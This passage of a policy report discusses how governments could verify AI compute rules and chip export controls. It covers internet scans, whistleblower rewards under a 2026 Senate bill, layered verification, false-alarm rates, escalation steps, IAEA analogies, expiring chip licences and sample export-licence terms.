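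Nvidia did not deny the findings, but replied that recent court cases had involved diversion of less than half of one percent and that smuggling is "a nonfactor". Court cases cover only smuggling that investigators have found and prosecuted, so that figure is closer to a minimum than an estimate of the total.

The identifiers may be the most useful part of Lava's data for a verifier. If Nvidia or a registry had recorded them at sale, BIS could look up who bought the 32 B300s and ask that buyer where the chips are. The buyer's answer would be better evidence than the internet address. Without such a record, the scan provides little more than a lead.

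The method also finds only careless operators. Lava advises operators to restrict access to the program, and those who do so no longer appear in scans. An operator deliberately hiding chips would probably have restricted access already.

### Whistleblowers and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

A hidden cluster needs people to install, power and repair it, and any of them could report it. If 50 people know about a cluster of 10,000 chips and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 64%. If only five people know, it falls to 10%. A reward that doubled each person's chance to 4% would raise these figures to 87% and 18%. All these estimates are probably too high, because people who work together on a secret tend to share loyalties. Baker and colleagues also say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes are, because that depends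 on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) would create rewards for reporting breaches of US export controls. Its main terms, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), are:

- The Commerce Secretary "may pay" a whistleblower whose original information leads to a fine. An award must be between 10% and 30% of the amount collected.
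- Within 60 days of a report, the Secretary must decide whether it is credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. Whistleblowers get an update at least every 90 days.
- People can report anonymously, including through a lawyer, but may have to reveal their identity to receive an award.
- Foreigners are eligible, which matters because most diversion happens abroad.

IAPS's *Issue Brief* calculates that a possible $1 billion fine against the chipmaker TSMC over chips for Huawei could have produced a $300 million whistleblower award. But awards depend on how much the government collects. If a smuggler owes $20 million and BIS recovers only $1 million before the company vanishes, the whistleblower gets between $100,000 and $300,000.

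The bill generally bars awards to compliance and internal audit staff, who are often the first to see a discrepancy. One exception lets them claim an award if they told a supervisor or a senior compliance officer and 120 days have passed, though servers can be moved across several borders in that time. Another applies if they reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation.

Employers may not dismiss, demote or harass whistleblowers. According to the full text on Congress.wiki (2026), a worker who sues successfully gets the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. These remedies are much less useful to a technician employed by a shell company in Malaysia, who would have to sue in a US district court and is probably better protected by anonymity.

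The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. The bill-tracking page *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, from wtfvote.us, lists the bill's latest action as "held at the desk" in the House, meaning it had not been sent to a committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its own version by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to wtfvote.us. A similar text reached the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, apparently as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's short summary of the defence bill that the House passed in July does not mention this text. Anyone hoping to claim a reward would first need to check whether the programme has become law.

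It is modelled on the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Lawfare reports that the SEC programme has awarded more than $2.2 billion. Awards there are also 10% to 30% of penalties, so whistleblowers must have helped with penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion. Some of those cases might have been discovered anyway. Lawfare says the programme's effect on violations is understudied, though existing research suggests that it has reduced financial reporting fraud and deterred insider trading. Rewards may work less well against chip smuggling, because the violators are often small foreign traders with few assets that the United States can seize.

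The bill also covers only export controls. An engineer who knows that a developer hid a training run from regulators in the EU or California could not claim an award under it unless the run also broke an export rule.

Governments can themselves look for insiders and intercept communications. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as a separate layer of verification that a state may be able to use without anyone's cooperation. But other states find the results hard to check, and a government that reveals how it learned of a site may lose the source.

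### How small a cluster each source can find

The sizes in the table are rough judgements based on the examples and arithmetic above, not measured limits.

| Source | Smallest cluster it might find | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| National ledger | More than 30,000 chips | Anything smaller than the combined error |
| One company's ledger | A few thousand chips | Purchases through many companies |
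| Power company records | Perhaps 2,000 chips (3 megawatts) | Own generators; sites with other heavy loads |
| Satellite and infrared images | Perhaps 10,000 chips (14 megawatts) in a new building | Existing buildings; small sites |
| Purchase and loan records | 2 to 72 chips, as in the cases above | Vague contracts; private cash sales |
| Internet scans | 32 chips or fewer | Any operator that restricts access |
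| Whistleblowers | Any size, but likelier at large sites | Small, loyal teams |

An operator could spread 10,000 chips over 50 sites with 200 chips each. Each site would draw 280 kilowatts, too little to stand out in a satellite image, and all 10,000 chips would fall within the national ledger's margin of error. To reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the operator would have to link the sites and train one model across them, because 200 chips working alone would need four years at the speed assumed earlier. Under an export rule, though, a single rack can be a violation.

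Ansari lists distributed training and more efficient algorithms among the main threats to regulating AI through compute. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given model every year, then two years from now 2,500 chips could do the work that takes 10,000 today. The smaller cluster would draw 3.5 megawatts and need fewer staff, so power records, satellite images and whistleblowers would be less likely to expose it.

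## Combining the checks and acting on a discrepancy

An operator can evade any one of these checks. Satellites miss a small cluster, a stolen key defeats a location ping, and a well-prepared fake site can pass a video call. Evading several checks at once is much harder if they don't all fail for the same reason. A verifier therefore needs checks with different weaknesses. It also needs a plan for what to do when one finds a discrepancy.

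### Six layers of verification

In their RAND working paper, Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals and sort the available methods into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that covers all four subgoals, so a fully built layer could in principle verify compliance alone.

| Layer | What it adds if another layer fails | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | A direct record of code and data, where outside measurements are too coarse | Design flaws; suppliers the verifier doesn't trust |
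| Network taps | A view of traffic between chips, if a chip's own report is forged | Encrypted traffic; links without taps |
| Sensors for power, heat and the like, plus re-computing samples of work | Signs of extra work that logs and taps missed | Runs small enough to fit within the measurement error; forged training records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Tips about hidden sites where no device is installed | Few accomplices, all loyal |
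| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts, even if nobody volunteers information | Well-rehearsed lies |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the operator's cooperation | Counterintelligence; findings that other states can't check |

Taps and sensors in a declared building can't reveal an undeclared one. The technical layers therefore also need a way to track chips from manufacture to disposal, or hardware that blocks forbidden work.

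The three layers that rely on people could be available to a verifier soonest, because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits only as a supplement, since a state can forge its own paperwork. A domestic regulator can reasonably give records more weight, because it can compel a company's suppliers and bank to produce theirs.

### Failures that several checks share

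Location pings, remote attestation and workload certificates can all depend on secret keys that one chipmaker put in its chips. If someone steals those keys, or finds a cheap way to extract them, all three checks can fail at once, so a regime that uses all three may have fewer independent safeguards than it appears to.

Such hardware has a history of security flaws. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Firmware updates can't fix every flaw, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

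Taps and sensors do not rely on the chipmaker's keys. But if the verifier analyses data from both on the same computers, anyone who compromised those computers could hide a discrepancy in either set.

The layers that rely on people also tend to fail together. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so an ordinary project has many potential witnesses. But a developer that confines a violation to ten carefully chosen people weakens whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence from human sources at the same time. Automation may make such small teams more common.

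A weakness shared by two checks can greatly increase how many violations both miss. If two independent checks each miss 20% of violations, only 4% of violations get past both. But if half of each check's misses come from a common cause that defeats both, such as a stolen key, about 11% get past both, even though each check still misses only 20%.

Layers of verification can also protect each other. Any of the people needed to tamper with thousands of chips might reveal it. An expert interviewed for the RAND paper said that changing an existing chip's design would normally leave a paper trail and need several levels of approval, so many people at the manufacturer would know about it.

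### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 500 of 100,000 exported chips have been diverted. A check flags 90% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It produces 450 true alarms and 995 false ones, so only 31% of the alarms are real. As with the classifier for training jobs, most alarms are false because violations are rare, with 199 compliant chips for every diverted one.

The verifier then applies a second, independent check to the flagged chips. This check confirms 90% of real diversions and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms.

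| | Diverted chips | Compliant chips | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 99,500 | |
| Flagged by the first check | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| Confirmed by the second | 405 | 50 | 89% |

One accusation in nine would still be wrong, and the two checks together would miss 95 of the 500 diverted chips. The verifier could instead apply both checks to every chip and follow up if either raised an alarm. It would then catch 495 of the diverted chips but also flag about 5,900 compliant ones, so only 8% of its alarms would be real. A single alarm is therefore a good reason to ask questions, but the verifier should not punish anyone unless the checks agree.

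The 89% figure depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If the first check is a ping and the second is a status report sent over the same network, a broken cable would stop both. The second check might then wrongly confirm 60% of the false alarms instead of 5%. That would leave 597 false alarms and 405 real ones, so the second check would raise the share of real alarms only from 31% to 40%.

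Shared failures can also cause a verifier to clear real diversions. If smugglers have prepared fake sites that pass a video call 80% of the time, the second check confirms only 90 of the 450 real diversions and clears the other 360. A verifier should ask what could make the second check wrong, and avoid checks that could fail for the same reason as the first.

Grouping alarms by buyer helps the verifier tell diversion from chance. A compliant buyer with 1,000 chips would have about ten false alarms. A buyer who had diverted ten chips would have about 19 alarms, and fewer than one compliant buyer in 100 would have that many by chance. A network outage would also produce many alarms at one buyer, so the verifier should rule that out before drawing a conclusion.

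For exports, Avellar suggests checking chips with pings first, then doing a video or on-site inspection if the pings show an anomaly. This order is sensible because the cheap pings cover every chip and limit the expensive inspections to suspicious cases.

### From a query to a penalty

Baker and colleagues propose responding to ambiguous findings in stages: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and then a temporary pause or a partial penalty. They don't set time limits. The limits below, in calendar days, are suggestions for a verifier of chips or compute.

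| Step | Evidence needed to start it | Time limit | The operator's chance to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Query | One unexplained alarm or mismatch | 7 days to answer | Gives a cause, such as repairs or a network fault |
| 2. Records request | No answer, or an answer the verifier can't confirm | 14 days | Supplies repair logs, invoices and delivery notes |
| 3. Video check | Missing or contradictory records | 2 days | Shows machines that the verifier picks during the call |
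| 4. Visit | Machines not shown, or signs of staging | Within 7 days, with a few hours' notice | Accompanies the inspectors and comments on their findings |
| 5. Suspension of deliveries or licence | Refusal of a visit, or a shortfall that the visit confirms | At once, with a review within 30 days | Gets a hearing within 10 days |
| 6. Penalty | Two independent kinds of evidence, at the standard the law requires | 30 days to reply to written charges | Replies in writing and may appeal |

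The verifier should close a case if a third party confirms the operator's explanation. If an operator says that 80 chips are with the manufacturer for repair, the manufacturer can confirm their serial numbers in an afternoon, and the operator then corrects its declaration. The verifier should still keep a record, because an operator could otherwise hide a large diversion as a series of small, plausible losses. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter this.

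The operator should have to preserve its logs from the day of the query. A refusal to cooperate should be a violation in itself, so that the verifier can act on it without proving what the operator was hiding.

The process can take up to 30 days from the query to the end of the visit stage. That is reasonable for a paperwork error but too slow for a training run that takes 29 days. The first query also warns a guilty operator. In the Super Micro case, the warning of an inspection allegedly led people to spend a night moving labels. If the shortfall is large, or the evidence could soon disappear, the verifier should start with an unannounced visit and ask for the records on arrival.

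Suspending operations needs stronger evidence than ordering a visit does, because a mistaken suspension is expensive. Switching off 10,000 chips for two weeks costs about $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour. Stopping future deliveries costs an honest operator less, so it is usually the better first measure.

When a tenant rents the chips, the verifier also has to work out who is to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers to report suspicious tenants. A provider that reports a tenant promptly is probably innocent, while one that stays silent about something it should have noticed may be complicit. The inference is fairly weak for small violations, which an honest provider could easily miss.

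### How nuclear inspectors handle discrepancies

The IAEA has dealt with discrepancies in states' declarations of nuclear material for decades, and Baker and colleagues adopt its test of whether a declaration is correct and complete. They report that a common IAEA response to an ambiguous finding is to re-establish a facility's physical inventory, which is slow and costly. The equivalent for compute would be to recount a whole cluster instead of a sample of 300 chips.

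The IAEA leaves punishment to states, referring apparent non-compliance to them mainly through the UN Security Council. It has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. An international compute inspectorate would probably also depend on governments for intelligence and enforcement.

The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into a weapon. It aims to detect a diversion within about one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. A compute verifier could likewise base its goals on how much time a violator needs, which in the earlier examples was 29 days with 10,000 chips and three days with 100,000.

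Baker and colleagues also estimate that the cost of most checks rises roughly in proportion to their speed. They add that saving a few hours may be pointless if officials then take days to decide what to do.

The analogy is limited because compute differs from nuclear material in several ways. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure has hardly needed to change, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given model. Nuclear work leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, but a finished computation may leave only files, which the operator can delete. Closely examining a training run may also expose the model itself, while recounting plutonium reveals few commercial secrets. The IAEA's deadlines and referral procedure therefore seem more useful to copy than its measurement techniques.

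### Detection without enforcement

Location tracking can show that a chip has gone to China, but it can't bring the chip back or switch it off, as the news site Infobae notes in its account of the Chip Security Act. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk on his plans for Congress, Foster (2025) described a data centre in Singapore that Nvidia inspected and found in order. He said it was empty within about two weeks.

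Detection still helps to stop later shipments, provided someone acts on it. Suppose a smuggler orders 1,000 chips a month for a year and diverts all of them. If missing replies trigger an alarm after 60 days and escalation takes another 30, the smuggler receives three or four shipments. Suspending deliveries at that point keeps at least 8,000 chips from the smuggler.

In 2025, Reuters reported that Foster was planning a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. According to Foster, the Chip Security Act, as introduced that May, required tracking but called only for a study of licensing. He now intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Operators would need licences for advanced chips, and each chip's licence would have to be verified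 before the chip could connect.

No text of the new bill is available, but Foster's talk suggests how it would work. An owner would renew a chip's licence about every six months. Whenever the chip started, it would check the licence against a trusted internal clock and would not run if the licence had expired. Six countries that control key parts of the chip supply chain could each hold part of the signing key, and any four together could issue a licence.

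An expiring licence is harder to block than a remote off-switch, because a smuggler can defeat the off-switch by unplugging the network cable, while a chip whose licence expires eventually stops working unless its owner gets a renewal. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) pointed out that if a server farm blocks outside connections, a remote management tool either does nothing or disables the device.

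With six-month licences, though, a smuggler who diverted 10,000 chips just after renewal could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP before the licences expired, six times the EU threshold. Monthly renewal would reduce this to about 10^25. The chips would also have to check their licences while running, because a check made only at start-up wouldn't stop a machine until its owner restarted it.

The best argument for remote disabling is that it would make diverted chips much less valuable. A buyer in China would pay little for a chip that might stop working within weeks, so fewer people would smuggle such chips. Foster adds that renewals would give governments regular leverage over operators that stop filing reports.

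The objections to on-chip licences also apply here, above all the risk that a hacker or a hostile government could shut down data centres. Foster himself says the licensing scheme needs a start-up process that nobody can bypass, and that Nvidia's public documents are unclear about whether a debug mode bypasses it.

If 0.1% of monthly license renewals failed for technical reasons, 100 of every 100,000 chips would stop working each month even though their owners had done nothing wrong. A grace period would protect those owners, but it would give smugglers the same extra time. According to CSIS, an early draft of the Chip Security Act prohibited features that could disable chips without due process. A licensing law would need similar protection.

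Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which the operator's own designated chips issue the licences while the verifier monitors them. The verifier would learn which chips were in use but could not shut any down. This would suit domestic regulators, who can already get a court order against an operator. The case for expiring licences is stronger for exports to places where regulators cannot rely on the courts, but regulators should first test these licences on new chips and with a generous appeals process.

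### A domestic reporting law

Take a law that requires developers to report training runs above 10^25 FLOP, in a country with 20 large operators. The main risks are an understated figure and an unreported run. A regulator could choose these checks:

- **Quarterly declarations of chips, chip-hours and measured utilisation.** These contain specific claims, so the regulator can prove a false one.
- **Billing records and power bills from outside companies.** They cost little and don't depend on the developer's honesty.
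- **Daily hashes of job logs.** Inspectors can then examine a run after it ends.
- **24 unannounced visits a year**, split between a lottery and the most suspicious sites as in the earlier example.
- **Auditors whom the regulator assigns and pays from a common fund.** They would check the calculation for any run declared just under the threshold and re-compute some of its segments where the records allow.
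- **Whistleblower rewards and power company records.** These are the main defence against undeclared sites, and probably the weakest part of the regime.

The regulator can leave out location pings and off-switches because it can send inspectors to a domestic site within hours, and its penalties apply to companies with assets in the country.

### A chip export licence

A government that licenses the export of 10,000 chips to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, has little power there, so it has most of its leverage before delivery.

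| Check | Why the licence includes it |
|---|---|
| Ownership search, and a comparison of the order with the site's power supply | It can stop a bad sale before any chips leave |
| Register of serial numbers | Customs officers and inspectors can identify a particular chip |
| Signed ping within 60 days of delivery, then every two weeks | It covers every connected chip cheaply between visits |
| Unannounced visits by an assigned auditor, who switches on a sample of about 300 chips | A stolen key doesn't help an operator with missing or dummy servers |
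| Tenant records, updated when a tenant or its owner changes | Location checks don't show who uses the chips |
| Anonymous reporting with rewards | Staff at the site may notice a removal before inspectors do |
| Delivery in four batches of 2,500 | The government can stop the remaining shipments |

The licence should require random visit dates. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, rightly objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill's "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice.

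Training-compute records are unnecessary here, because the licence limits where the chips are and who uses them, not how many operations they perform.

Shipping the chips in batches provides most of the enforcement. Each batch ships only after the previous one has responded to pings and passed a visit, so a dishonest buyer can steal 2,500 chips, rather than 10,000, before deliveries stop. Four visits a year at $20,000 each, plus pings at $12.50 per chip, would cost about $205,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the price of the chips at $30,000 each. Waiting for each batch to pass could easily cost an honest buyer more than that, so the auditor should visit within days of installation.
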